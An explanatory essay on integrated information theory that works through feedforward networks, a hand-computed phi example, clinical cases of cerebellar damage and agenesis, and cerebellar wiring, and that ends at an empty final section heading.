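# Do feedforward networks and the unconscious cerebellum refute integration-based theories of consciousness?

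## What integration-based theories say about which systems are conscious

According to integration-based theories of consciousness, a system is conscious because of the way its parts act on one another. "Conscious" here means only that there is something it is like to be the system, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache. The best known of these theories is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and has revised several times since. IIT includes a mathematical procedure that applies in principle to anything with interacting parts, such as a brain or a circuit board, and gives an answer on whether it is conscious, how conscious it is, and in what way.

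Critics have found some awkward counterexamples to theories this general. According to IIT, feedforward networks, in which signals never return to a unit they have passed through, have no consciousness, however clever their behaviour. On the same theory, some very simple grids of logic gates have a great deal of consciousness. The cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons and looks about as intricate as the cortex, yet it seems to add nothing to experience. How much these cases weaken the theories depends on what the theories commit their defenders to.

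### From the dynamic core to IIT

The modern history of integration-based theories starts with the dynamic core hypothesis, which Tononi and the biologist Gerald Edelman published in 1998. They began with the idea that every experience seems to come as a whole and to be one of a vast number that the same person could have had instead. They proposed that the brain activity behind experience should share both features, and they tied this to dynamical complexity, a measure that is high when a network's activity is both unified and varied. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that the hypothesis linked neural activity to experience without specifying a sufficient condition for it. Finding high dynamical complexity in an unconscious system, such as a storm, would therefore not have refuted the hypothesis.

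Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, argued that consciousness in any system corresponds to the system's capacity to integrate information. A photodiode can tell light from dark, but it has only two states, so it generates one bit of information. A person who sees a blank screen light up generates far more, because they rule out every other scene they might have seen. But having many states isn't enough for consciousness. A camera chip with a million photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and nobody thinks it sees. Its photodiodes don't interact, so if someone sawed the chip into a million pieces, each would work as before, whereas disconnecting the parts of the brain that underlie experience is disastrous. On Tononi's view, the capacity that matters is therefore the information a system has as a whole, beyond what its parts have separately.

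Recurrent processing theory, which comes from the study of vision, reaches a position close to IIT's. Victor Lamme, a Dutch neuroscientist, holds that a percept becomes conscious when later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones. The first forward sweep through the visual system can categorize a picture and even guide a response, but on his view nobody sees anything until the return signals arrive. He takes these signals to be sufficient for consciousness in a brain as well as necessary, without the frontal areas that support report. The theory has no formula comparable to IIT's and leaves open whether a loop between two transistors would be enough. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* lists it among biological theories, together with Edelman's own idea of "reentrant" processing, and follows the philosopher Ned Block in putting information integration in a different class.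 For the cases at issue here, the similarity between recurrent processing theory and IIT matters more. Both are causal structure theories, which hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system interact, even where the behaviour would be the same without that structure. Both make loops necessary, so both imply that a feedforward network has no experience.

### From properties of experience to requirements on a system

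Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. IIT starts with properties that every conceivable experience is supposed to have, called "axioms", and pairs each with a "postulate", a requirement on whatever physical system has the experience. Most neuroscience instead starts with the brain and asks which activity goes with experience.

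| Property of experience | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|
| Existence: there is experience | Its units must affect something and be open to effects |
| Intrinsicality: the experience exists for the one who has it | The system must have this power over itself |
| Information: it is this specific experience | The system's present state must pick out a specific past state and a specific next state |
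| Integration: it is one whole | It must do so as a whole, in a way that no division into parts preserves |
| Exclusion: it has definite borders | One definite set of units must do it, no more and no fewer |
| Composition: it has structure | Subsets of the units must have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

Someone who wakes up and sees a bed against a white wall sees the left and right halves of the room as one scene, which is integration. They don't see the wall behind their head, which is exclusion.

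The step from the left column to the right isn't a deduction, and IIT's defenders call it an inference to a good explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* notes that an epiphenomenalist might resist this step. An epiphenomenalist agrees that experience exists but denies that it causes anything, and so has no reason to accept that existing means having causal power. Barrett and colleagues don't challenge the axioms, but they remark that exclusion isn't obvious from introspection.

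Albantakis and colleagues claim that the requirements are necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They argue that the requirements are necessary because no one can conceive of an experience that lacks any of the matching properties, and sufficient because nothing else is essential to experience, since one can conceive of experiences without a sense of self, space, or passing time. The argument for sufficiency is weaker. Even if the list of essential properties is complete, it doesn't follow that every physical system with the corresponding causal properties has an experience. That conclusion rests on a further proposal, that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within such a system. Most of the difficulties about logic gates arise from this proposal.

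### φ, complexes, exclusion and Φ

The theory has two main quantities, and it's easy to run them together.

System integrated information (φs in IIT 4.0, or φ for short) measures how much of its power over its own past and future states a system loses when it is cut at its weakest point. Cutting a connection means replacing its signal with random noise. The weakest point matters because a system that can be cut somewhere without losing any of this power is really two separate systems, however strong the connections within each half.

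Many overlapping sets of units in one network can have φ above zero, but under the exclusion postulate, a set is conscious only if it has more φ than every set that overlaps it. Such a set is called a complex. In a three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, one pair has a φ of 0.17, the full trio has 0.13, and one member of the pair on its own has 0.06. The pair is therefore the complex, and the trio has no experience of its own even though it is integrated. The same comparison determines the scale of description, such as whether the units are neurons, groups of neurons or molecules.

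Exclusion has the odd consequence that whether a set of units is conscious can depend on what lies outside it, since a new connection might create a larger set with higher φ. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that this conflicts with intrinsicality, the idea that experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues answer that intrinsicality makes consciousness independent of any outside observer's point of view but still allows outside matter to influence it.

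Structure integrated information, Φ, comes in once a complex has been found. It is the sum of the integrated information of all the parts and relations within the complex, and IIT 4.0 identifies it with the quantity of consciousness. Roughly, φ settles where there is a subject and Φ how much experience the subject has. They can come far apart. Albantakis and colleagues compare two networks of six units, both of which form a complex. In one, the units stand in a ring and each copies its neighbour; its Φ is 7.65. In the other, the units have varied and overlapping connections, and Φ is 6,747. (Earlier versions used the symbol Φ for other quantities, so a value of Φ means little without its version.)

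### A loop and a chain, worked by hand

Suppose a system has two units, A and B, each on or off. At every tick of a clock, each unit takes on the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off, then at the next tick A will certainly be off and B on.

Now cut the connection from B to A, so that A's next state is a coin flip. The probability of the state the intact pair was bound to enter drops from 1 to ½. In IIT 4.0 the loss is

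φ = p × log₂(p / p_cut),

where p is the probability with the system intact and p_cut the probability after the cut. Here that gives 1 × log₂(1 / ½) = 1. The unit is the "ibit", a bit weighted by a probability. One must also run the sum backwards, asking how well the pair's past state accounts for its present one, and keep the smaller of the two results. By symmetry the backward loss is 1 ibit as well. Cutting the connection from A to B costs the same. Cutting both leaves two coin flips, a probability of ¼, and a loss of 2 ibits.

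Every cut causes some loss, so φ is above zero. To compare the cuts fairly and find the weakest, one divides each loss by the number of possible connections the cut severs. The results are 1/1, 1/1 and 2/2, a tie, which IIT 4.0 breaks in favour of the cut with the largest loss before division. The loop therefore has a φ of 2 ibits. Neither unit has any φ alone, because neither acts on itself. If no larger set containing the pair has a higher φ, the pair is a complex and, according to IIT, conscious to a minute degree.

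If we now remove the connection from B to A, B still copies A, but nothing in the pair determines A's next state, so we treat that state as a coin flip from the start. Each of the two next states that remain possible has a probability of ½, against ¼ by chance, which gives the pair ½ × log₂(½ / ¼) = ½ ibit of power over its own state. Cutting the connection from A to B would remove the full ½ ibit. But there is no connection from B to A, so a cut in that direction leaves the probability at ½. The ratio of the probabilities before and after the cut is 1, and its logarithm is 0, so the loss is zero. This is the weakest cut, so the chain's φ is exactly 0.

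The result extends to feedforward networks of any size. Any such network can be divided into two parts so that all the connections between them run in one direction. A cut in the other direction changes nothing, because there are no connections to sever, so φ is zero. More generally, φ is zero unless every unit can reach every other along some path. A loop somewhere in the network isn't enough to make the whole network conscious, although the loop may be a small complex on its own.

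### Feedforward systems did not always score zero

IIT now implies that purely feedforward systems are not conscious, but its original version did not. Tononi's 2004 measure added the information passing in both directions across the weakest division of a system into two parts, so a one-way connection still contributed to Φ. In one of his examples, a chain of four elements, each driving the next with no feedback, formed a single complex with a Φ of 10 bits.

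Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, used a different measure, which compared what a system's present state reveals about its past with what the parts reveal separately. If unit A sends signals to unit B but receives none back, B's state reveals A's previous state, but neither unit's state reveals anything about that unit's own past, so φ is 1 bit. A tree-shaped feedforward network, of a kind engineers used for pattern recognition, had a φ of 0.3 bits with every element silent and 1 bit with every element firing. In grid-like feedforward networks, φ grew with size. They criticized such architectures as inefficient at integrating information.

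Applying each formula to the two pairs above gives the following.

| Version | Loop | One-way chain |
|---|---|---|
| Tononi, 2004 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Albantakis and colleagues (IIT 4.0) | 2 ibits | 0 |

IIT 3.0 was the first version of the theory to assign feedforward systems zero integrated information. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) assessed integration with cuts in one direction at a time. They reported that there can be "true 'zombies'", unconscious feedforward systems that do whatever some conscious complex does. Albantakis and colleagues defend the one-way cut by arguing that a unit which can't affect the rest of a system, or which the rest can't affect, isn't truly part of it from the system's own point of view.

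Tononi had insisted on the unity of experience for ten years while using formulas that gave feedforward systems a positive score. So unity alone doesn't imply that these systems are unconscious. That conclusion also requires the premise about two-way interaction, which a critic could reject while keeping the rest of the theory.

### The contrast with functionalism

Functionalism is the view that consciousness depends on the functions a system performs, however they are carried out. The standard example in neuroscience is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s. On this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once, mostly outside awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to these processes, so that the person can remember it, reason with it and talk about it. Global workspace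 theorists hold that this broadcast is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. The brain may well use feedback loops to achieve it, but another mechanism that did the same job would also suffice.

According to IIT, systems that behave identically can differ in consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three circuits of three units each, all of which work like a tollbooth that counts eight coins and then opens the gate. The circuits behave the same way and step through eight internal states in the same order. They differ only in which units drive which. The first is a complex with a Φ of 21.01 ibits, and the second is a complex with a Φ of 3.64 ibits. The third has a φ of zero because one of its units drives the other two and receives no input from them, so the circuit splits into two tiny complexes.

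Many functionalists would want to compare two systems' internal organisation, not just their outputs, before calling them mentally alike. In this example even the sequence of internal states matches, yet IIT still assigns the circuits different experiences. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, accept the large-scale implication that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing.

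### Strong and weak IIT

How much a counterexample weakens IIT depends on which claim it targets. Barrett and colleagues use a distinction between strong and weak IIT that Pedro Mediano and others proposed in 2022. According to strong IIT, an experience anywhere in the universe is identical to a cause-effect structure of the kind IIT's formulas describe. According to weak IIT, measures of integration and information correlate with consciousness, and help to explain it, in particular experimental settings, which in practice means brains. Weak IIT is similar in approach to the dynamic core hypothesis of 1998.

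The published theory has moved toward a stronger claim. *Problems with theories that equate consciousness with information or information processing* traces the change in wording, from saying in 2004 that consciousness "corresponds to" the capacity to integrate information to saying a few years later that it "is" integrated information. The contrast is real but slightly overstated, because the 2004 paper already concluded that consciousness is a fundamental quantity and that people could build conscious artefacts.

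Experiments on sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury fit the theory, but Barrett and colleagues judge that they fit weak IIT just as well as strong IIT. The evidence therefore doesn't favour the identity claim, which is the source of the theory's strange consequences. A researcher who holds only weak IIT can set aside the implication that a grid of logic gates is conscious, but must still account for the cerebellum, because it is part of a human brain.

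### Three forms of counterexample

IIT can be challenged with three kinds of system. The first is a system that IIT implies is conscious but that plainly seems not to be, such as a large grid of identical logic gates. The second is one that IIT implies is unconscious but that behaves exactly as a conscious system would, such as a feedforward copy of a recurrent network. The third is one that seems highly connected but unconscious, such as the cerebellum.

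The evidence on these three cases is quite uneven. Only intuition counts against a grid being conscious, since a grid can't report whether it has experiences. The evidence that a feedforward copy is conscious is its behaviour, which IIT's defenders reject as a guide. Critics reply that a theory that sets behaviour aside can't be tested, which is the core of what they call the unfolding argument. The evidence on the cerebellum is better, because people who have lost it can describe their experience. According to Tononi and Koch, they don't complain of any loss of consciousness, although the human cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

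The cerebellum threatens IIT only if its integrated information is high. If it is low, IIT correctly predicts that the cerebellum is unconscious. φ doesn't depend directly on the number of neurons or connections, as the camera chip example was meant to show. Nobody has computed φ for the cerebellum, because the number of possible divisions grows extremely fast with the number of units. Barrett and colleagues argue that φ isn't even well defined for a real brain, because the formulas assume that a system's next state depends only on its present state, while in the usual models of brain activity it also depends on earlier states. Both sides therefore have to argue from the cerebellum's anatomy and from what happens to people who lack one.

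## What happens to people who lose or never had a cerebellum

The cerebellum lies beneath the back of the brain and makes up about a tenth of its mass. The neuron counts that most writers on consciousness quote come from *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009). The researchers used the brains of four men who had died between the ages of 50 and 71 without cognitive impairment. They ground up each main region in detergent, which breaks cells open but leaves their nuclei whole, and spread the nuclei evenly through liquid. They counted the nuclei in a small sample under a microscope and scaled the count up to the whole volume. To tell neurons from other cells, they added an antibody that sticks to a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons. They estimated that the cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the brain's total, and the cerebral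 cortex has 16 billion, or 19%.

The estimate of around 86 billion neurons in the whole brain comes from only four brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that this sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study with the same technique, on five elderly women, found an average of 67 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the original figure and stressed how hard it is to do such work on human brains after death. The dispute hardly affects the comparison between the cerebellum and the cortex. Earlier researchers, using other methods, had put the cerebellum at 70 or 101 billion neurons, while the highest count for the cortex among the studies collected in *The uniqueness of the human brain* is 32 billion, so on any of these figures most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum.

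### Three claims about the cerebellum

Someone who says that the cerebellum has nothing to do with consciousness could mean any of the following:

- The cerebellum isn't necessary for consciousness. A person can be conscious without one.
- It doesn't shape the contents of a person's experience. What they see, feel and think would be the same without it.
- It has no experience of its own. There is nothing it is like to be a cerebellum.

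It is easy to confuse whether the cerebellum is necessary for consciousness, whether it has experience of its own, and whether it shapes a person's experience. For comparison, a person can be conscious without eyes, and an eye presumably has no experience of its own, but a sighted person's eyes still shape what they experience.

According to IIT's defenders, the cerebellum lies outside the complex that makes up a person's consciousness. If so, a person should be able to be conscious without it. But signals from the cerebellum could still change activity inside the complex, as signals from the eyes do. IIT therefore doesn't depend on the claim that the cerebellum has no effect on the contents of consciousness, and evidence against that claim isn't automatically evidence against IIT.

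### Damage in adulthood

Strokes, tumours and surgery can destroy parts of an adult's cerebellum. The most obvious result is that patients lose the smooth coordination of their movements. *Cerebellar Contributions to Action and Cognition* (2025) notes that doctors had reported almost no changes in thought or emotion in such patients before brain imaging prompted them to look.

In 1998 the neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described 20 patients with damage confined to the cerebellum. *Schmahmann's syndrome* (Manto and Mariën, 2015) recounts that the patients had a neurological examination, a bedside test of their mental state, neuropsychological tests, and brain scans. They had trouble with planning, switching between tasks, finding words, abstract reasoning, spatial thinking, and holding things in mind. Some had flattened emotions or behaved oddly, and some made grammatical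 errors in speech. Schmahmann and Sherman called this pattern the cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome.

The syndrome is evidence that the cerebellum matters for thought, but also that these patients were conscious. To take a verbal fluency test, even badly, a patient must be awake, understand the instructions and try to answer. The tests don't show whether the patients' experience had changed. A patient with flattened emotions may feel less than before, or may feel as much but show less.

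The evidence for the syndrome itself has weaknesses. *The Cerebellar Cognitive Affective Syndrome*, a meta-analysis, points out that the studies are small and that researchers often selected their patients instead of including everyone they saw. Some studies included patients whose damage extended beyond the cerebellum. The symptoms are also subtle in adults, according to *Recent Advances in the Treatment of Cerebellar Disorders*, which describes Schmahmann's suggestion that patients could partly make up for a cerebellar deficit by turning their conscious attention to the problem. Some patients did do better when they performed an action deliberately instead of automatically. This is roughly what we would expect if the cerebellum mainly supports skills that run without much awareness, but the evidence comes from only a handful of cases.

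After surgeons remove part of a child's cerebellum, the child may partly or completely lose speech, a condition called cerebellar mutism. Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026) report in *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* that equivalent damage in adults has much milder effects or none of this kind. A mute child can't describe what they experience, but losing speech doesn't mean losing consciousness. Doctors would make the same distinction for an adult with a language disorder.

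Adults with cerebellar damage can answer questions, but they have mostly been asked about words, shapes and plans. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* mentions research on how damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential to memory, changes the kinds of conscious thoughts people have, but reports no known similar research on cerebellar patients. When Tononi wrote in 2004 that lesions and ablations indicate that the cerebellum makes a minimal direct contribution to experience, he was relying largely on the absence of complaints. Doctors would almost certainly have noticed if cerebellar damage abolished consciousness, but they could easily have missed a moderate change in what experience is like.

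### People born without a cerebellum

Most adult patients keep a good part of their cerebellum. The people with the least are those born without one, a very rare condition called cerebellar agenesis.

The best-known case is a 24-year-old woman whom Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2014) describe in *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis*. She came to hospital because she had felt dizzy and unsteady for more than 20 years and had been suffering from nausea and vomiting for about a month. CT and MRI scans showed no cerebellar tissue. According to her mother, she could not stand unaided until she was four or walk until she was seven. She never ran or jumped, and nobody could understand her speech until she was six. As an adult she was married with a daughter. Her doctors judged her movement to be moderately impaired and her mental abilities mildly so, although she had never gone to school,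 which probably contributed to the mental impairment.

Her doctors don't seem to have set out to study her consciousness, but she came to hospital because of dizziness and nausea. These are experiences, and she was able to notice, remember and complain of them.

*Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) adds two older patients from Canada. One was an accountant, whose age the paper gives as 55 in one place and 64 in another. She had lived with a diagnosis of cerebral palsy and sought help for back pain, which her doctors attributed to the strain of keeping her trunk steady. The other was a 70-year-old retired mechanic who had headaches and worsening balance. Both had slurred speech, jerky eye movements, an unsteady walk, and difficulty judging the reach of their movements, but normal strength and sensation. Doctors generally test sensation by asking patients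 what they can feel, so the normal result is again a kind of report. The mechanic, whose mother had taken him out of school after the fifth grade, also described a fairly complicated feeling he had always had, that aspects of his health were hidden from him.

A man known as H.C. died in London in 1939, aged 76, and anatomists found by chance that he had only a small nodule of tissue in place of a cerebellum. Stories later circulated that he had moved normally. The neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein dismissed them in 1994 as a medical myth, since he knew of no evidence about how H.C. had moved in life. Boyd (2010), in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*, then described H.C.'s medical notes and death certificate, which had since been found. The certificate listed his occupation as manual labourer. A neurologist who examined him in his late sixties found his speech slow and slurred and his general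 knowledge limited, but credited him with "a fair memory for recent and remote events concerning himself". He had no delusions then, but developed them a year later, along with memory problems. As Boyd acknowledges, these records do not prove that H.C. moved normally when he was young, but they do suggest that he could recall his past and talk about it.

Not every patient does so well. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a 61-year-old man with severe cognitive impairment and a 26-year-old woman with mild impairment. Their brain scans were almost the same, with only a small remnant in the middle of where the cerebellum should be and normal structures above it. Leck and Pickett's list of published cases includes several foetuses and newborn babies, some with other brain malformations. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria*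 adds that, because mortality is high, data on how living patients behave are few and inconsistent. The adults whom neurologists see and then describe in journals are probably a lucky minority.

It is also unclear whether the cerebellum is ever completely absent. NORD's *Cerebellar Agenesis* (1992), a regularly updated guide from the US National Organization for Rare Disorders, reports that small remnants are usually present. This makes little difference here, because such a small remnant can't contain anything close to the usual 69 billion neurons.

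Selection doesn't matter much here either, because one clear case would be enough to show that a person can be conscious without a cerebellum, and there are several. If we accept that a woman who complains of nausea feels sick, the evidence is about as strong as evidence on consciousness gets.

### Compensation

One might object that findings from people born without a cerebellum don't apply to ordinary brains. Perhaps the cerebellum contributes to consciousness in most people, but in these patients other parts of the brain took over its work early in life.

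People can partly compensate for a missing cerebellum. The woman whom Yu and colleagues studied eventually learned to walk and speak, and Boyd concludes that the nervous system's ability to adapt is remarkable but perhaps never perfect. How it adapts is largely unknown. Age affects recovery differently in the cerebellum than in the cortex. When a young child loses the language areas of the cortex, other areas can often take over, whereas the same loss in an adult leaves lasting problems. Damage to the cerebellum around the time of birth, however, has profound effects on movement, language and thinking, and raises the chance of an autism diagnosis, while comparable damage in adults tends to have milder cognitive effects. Diedrichsen and McDougle discuss the idea that the cerebellum helps to set up circuits in the cortex during childhood, after which the cortex can manage many cognitive tasks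 without it. They doubt that this is the full explanation, because damage to the parts of the cerebellum that control movement causes severe clumsiness at any age.

If they are right about development, the rest of the brain only partly compensates for a missing cerebellum. It would be odd if it fully replaced the cerebellum's contribution to consciousness but replaced its contribution to walking and speech so poorly. The objection is also weaker for adults who have a stroke, because their brains have not had a childhood in which to reorganise around the damage. But these adults have usually lost only part of the cerebellum. Settling the matter would require an adult who suddenly lost all of it and nothing else, and who could then describe the difference.

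If other parts of the brain can compensate for a missing cerebellum, then a person can be conscious without one, so the cerebellum isn't necessary for consciousness. But compensation does make agenesis weaker evidence of what the cerebellum contributes in everyone else.

### Damage to the cortex and thalamus

Tononi contrasts the cerebellum with the thalamocortical system, which consists of the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Clinical textbooks list widespread destruction of the cortex on both sides of the brain as a cause of coma.

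Coppola (*A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, 2023) thinks the evidence that widespread damage to the cortex alone ends consciousness is weaker than it looks. Most of the patients had suffered poisoning or metabolic failure, which may have harmed deeper structures too. Large but incomplete damage to the cortex tends to alter experience without ending it. People with damage to both parietal lobes may be aware of only one part of a scene and struggle to take in the whole. One eight-year-old with almost no frontal lobes had trouble with attention and abstract thought but relatively normal emotions, language and memory.

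Coppola describes more dramatic effects deeper in the brain. In three studies, researchers stimulated the thalamus of monkeys or other primates under anaesthesia. Activity in the cortex returned to something like its waking state, and signs of wakefulness such as movement increased. He concludes that only damage to the brain's oldest regions seems to abolish experience completely. He also argues that people and animals without a cortex can behave in ways that suggest basic experiences.

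This last point is awkward for anyone who uses agenesis to locate consciousness. If a person can have some experience without a cortex, then the cortex isn't strictly necessary for consciousness either, yet most researchers, including IIT's defenders, think most human experience arises there. A part of the brain may therefore contribute to consciousness when it is present, even if people can be conscious without it. The remaining difference between the two conditions is mostly that an accountant without a cerebellum can explain where her back hurts, while observers have to infer experience in people without a cortex from much simpler behaviour.

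### Whether the cerebellum shapes experience

The claim that the cerebellum doesn't affect the contents of experience has become harder to defend as researchers have learned more about what the cerebellum does. According to Diedrichsen and McDougle, most of the human cerebellum probably has little to do with controlling movement. It receives signals from areas of the cortex involved in thought and perception and sends signals back. Brain imaging shows that separate regions of the cerebellum become active during language, social understanding, working memory and imagination.

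Brain scans may show activity in the cerebellum during a process that would continue normally without it. The signal mostly reflects the cerebellum's input and the first stage of its processing, and reveals little about its output. For instance, the cerebellum responds strongly when the meaning of a sentence takes an unexpected turn, yet *Cerebellar Contributions to Action and Cognition* reports that patients with cerebellar disorders seem about as sensitive to such surprises as healthy people.

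Stimulation experiments are better evidence, because researchers change the cerebellum and measure the result. Coppola cites experiments in which magnetic pulses over the cerebellum affected people's short-term memory for visual sequences, their ability to tell which way things moved, and their perception of emotion. A meta-analysis of 44 studies found a medium-sized effect on perceptual accuracy. A person may see the same moving dots but judge them less well, so accuracy isn't quite the same as experience. The pulses may work by disturbing the cortical areas the cerebellum connects to, but that would still influence what the person perceives.

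The cerebellum may also affect people's sense that they control their actions. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue*, published in 2026, reviews evidence that the cerebellum helps compare the expected results of a movement with the actual ones. In one early experiment, part of the cerebellum became more active when people moved and didn't feel the touch they expected. If this comparison contributes to the feeling of having done something oneself, the cerebellum contributes to a feature of nearly all waking experience.

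A few researchers suspect that the cerebellum affects not only what people experience but whether they are conscious at all. *The complexity of the stream of consciousness* analysed how brain activity changes over time at different levels of consciousness, and found some relevant variation in the cerebellum as well as in the cortex and the structures below it. In *Cerebellar Purkinje cell firing promotes conscious recovery from anesthesia state*, researchers used light to activate the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex in anaesthetised animals. The animals' brain waves recovered sooner from deep anaesthesia, and silencing the same neurons delayed recovery. The researchers traced the effect through the thalamus to the motor cortex. But the cerebellum could help to wake the brain without being part of what is conscious. Coppola makes a similar point about the first study's imaging results.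 The cerebellum may change with consciousness because it depends on something else that changes, or because conscious people think and plan more.

Recent reviews have focused more on cognition than on experience. *The cognitive cerebellum*, from January 2026, collects evidence of cognitive impairment in inherited cerebellar diseases and of cerebellar activity during tasks that involve no movement. Two months later, Diedrichsen and McDougle still call the exact nature of the cerebellum's contribution an unsolved mystery. On present evidence, the cerebellum probably shapes the contents of experience to some extent, at least through the cortex, but nobody has shown that it does so more directly.

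### Whether the cerebellum has experience of its own

Patients can't reveal whether the cerebellum has experiences separate from theirs. If it does, removing it would end those experiences, but the patient would have nothing to report, because the experiences were never the patient's. The patient would say the same things if the cerebellum had felt nothing. So although the many people who live without a cerebellum are good evidence that it isn't necessary for consciousness, they aren't evidence about whether it has experiences of its own.

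IIT's defenders leave open the possibility that there is some experience in the cerebellum. In 2004 Tononi suggested that it might consist of many small complexes, each with a low value of Φ as he then defined it. *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, which compares IIT with two rival theories, quotes a 2023 paper in which Tononi and colleagues allow for tiny separate entities, which they call "ontological dust", in the cerebellum and elsewhere. Under IIT, then, the cerebellum may contain many minute experiences that no one could report.

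*Carving Nature at Its Joints* objects that no part of the cerebellum could count as a separate entity, because the cortex is connected to nearly every region of the brain. The objection seems to confuse connection with overlap. Two complexes can send each other signals as long as they don't share any units. The connections would be a problem for IIT if they gave the cortex and cerebellum together a higher φ than the cortex alone, because the cerebellum would then be part of the person's own complex. Whether they do depends on how the cerebellum is wired internally and to the rest of the brain.

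## Whether the cerebellum's wiring gives it low integrated information

IIT's defenders hold that the cerebellum has little integrated information because its neurons form small, separate units and mostly pass signals in one direction. Anatomists have known the basic circuit for more than a century. The same few types of cell appear in nearly the same arrangement throughout the cerebellum, so a description of one small piece largely describes the whole.

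### From mossy fibres to deep nuclei

Mossy fibres are one of two kinds of fibre that bring signals into the cerebellum. They come from the spinal cord and several parts of the brainstem, including the pons, which relays signals from the cerebral cortex. Schmitt, Morawska and colleagues (2026) describe the rest of the route in *The Cerebellar Connectome*. Mossy fibres excite granule cells, tiny cells that make up nearly all of the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons. A granule cell's axon rises towards the surface, splits in two and runs sideways as a parallel fibre. Parallel fibres excite Purkinje cells, large flat neurons arranged in rows across their path. One Purkinje cell may receive signals from more than 100,000 parallel fibres.

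Purkinje cells provide the only output from the cerebellar cortex, the organ's folded outer sheet. They inhibit the deep nuclei, clusters of neurons near the cerebellum's centre. Side branches of the incoming fibres excite these nuclei, so the Purkinje cells adjust a signal that would otherwise pass more or less straight through. The nuclei send signals to the brainstem and, via the thalamus, to the cerebral cortex.

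The other input comes from climbing fibres. They start in the inferior olive, in the brainstem, cross to the opposite side and strongly excite the Purkinje cells. An adult Purkinje cell normally has just one climbing fibre. Many researchers think this fibre carries error signals that train the cell to respond differently to its parallel fibres.

Along this main route, no signal returns to a cell it has already passed through, so IIT's defenders describe the cerebellum as mainly feedforward. They also call it modular, because the cerebellar cortex consists of narrow strips, and the Purkinje cells in a strip share a source of climbing fibres and a target in the deep nuclei. Tononi argued in 2004 that patches of cerebellar cortex tend to become active independently, with little interaction between distant ones. He cited, among other evidence, a 1998 paper by Cohen and Yarom on the patches of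 activity that appear when researchers stimulate mossy fibres.

The number of neurons matters less in such an arrangement. Most of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, which have no direct connections with one another, a little like the photodiodes in a camera chip. In the cerebral cortex, neighbouring neurons excite each other, and areas with different jobs, such as detecting colour or motion, exchange signals over long distances. Tononi and Koch argue that this combination of specialised parts and rapid interaction gives a system high integrated information.

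### The simulated networks

Tononi illustrated the argument with a simulated network of three eight-unit modules, with many connections within each module and very few between them. By his 2004 measure, each module had a Φ of 20 bits and the whole network had only 5. He also ran a computer search for the wiring that would give eight units the highest Φ, and it reached 74 bits. In that network, every unit had a different set of connections, yet each could reach all the others. Tononi compared it to the cortex and thalamus.

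Balduzzi and Tononi found the same pattern in 2008 with a different formula. Their modules had four units each, and a unit fired if it received at least two signals. When all the units were silent, φ was 1.2 bits for each module and 0.7 bits for the whole network. They made the general point that connecting well-integrated modules doesn't produce a well-integrated whole if the links between them form a bottleneck.

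The 2014 paper that introduced IIT 3.0 analyzed a network of six logic gates arranged in three pairs and applied the result to the cerebellum. Every gate was connected to the rest, directly or indirectly, so the whole network was integrated, but each pair had a higher Φ than the whole. Under the exclusion postulate, the pairs were therefore complexes and the whole network was not. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with eight units in four pairs, which form four minimal complexes with very low Φ.

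These simulations support the claim that if a network consists of modules that barely interact, it won't form a large complex with high integrated information. The researchers built in this modularity rather than deriving it from measurements of the cerebellum, so the simulations can't show whether the real organ is modular enough. Tononi's modules were also wired differently from cerebellar tissue. They had dense connections among their units, whereas a strip of cerebellum mostly sends signals one way.

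Modular wiring and feedforward wiring are separate reasons to expect low integrated information. A purely feedforward cerebellum would contain no complexes larger than a single neuron, while a modular one with loops inside each module would contain a great many.

Tononi's group has become more confident that the cerebellum's wiring gives it low integrated information. In 2004, Tononi wrote that cerebellar connections "may not be organized" in a way that generates a large complex, and the 2014 paper said that the anatomy "could" explain the cerebellum's lack of consciousness. In 2021, Ellia and colleagues wrote that the cerebellum's architecture "rules out" high values of Φ, although they described their figure of the eight-unit network as purely illustrative. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) lists the cerebellum among the facts that IIT explains.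 The cerebellum-like models in these papers have at most 24 units.

*The Problem with Phi* raises a different doubt, arguing that IIT gets little credit for the cerebellum if a rival theory based on some arbitrary property could make the same prediction. It invents such a rival as an illustration. The worry is fair, because neurologists knew that people could be conscious without a cerebellum long before Tononi proposed IIT, and any theory that ties consciousness to two-way signalling in the cortex can accommodate the fact. Unlike most rivals, IIT has a formula that could, in principle, give the wrong answer. The cerebellum would be a much more impressive success for IIT if someone had calculated the formula's result for it.

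### Loops in the cerebellum

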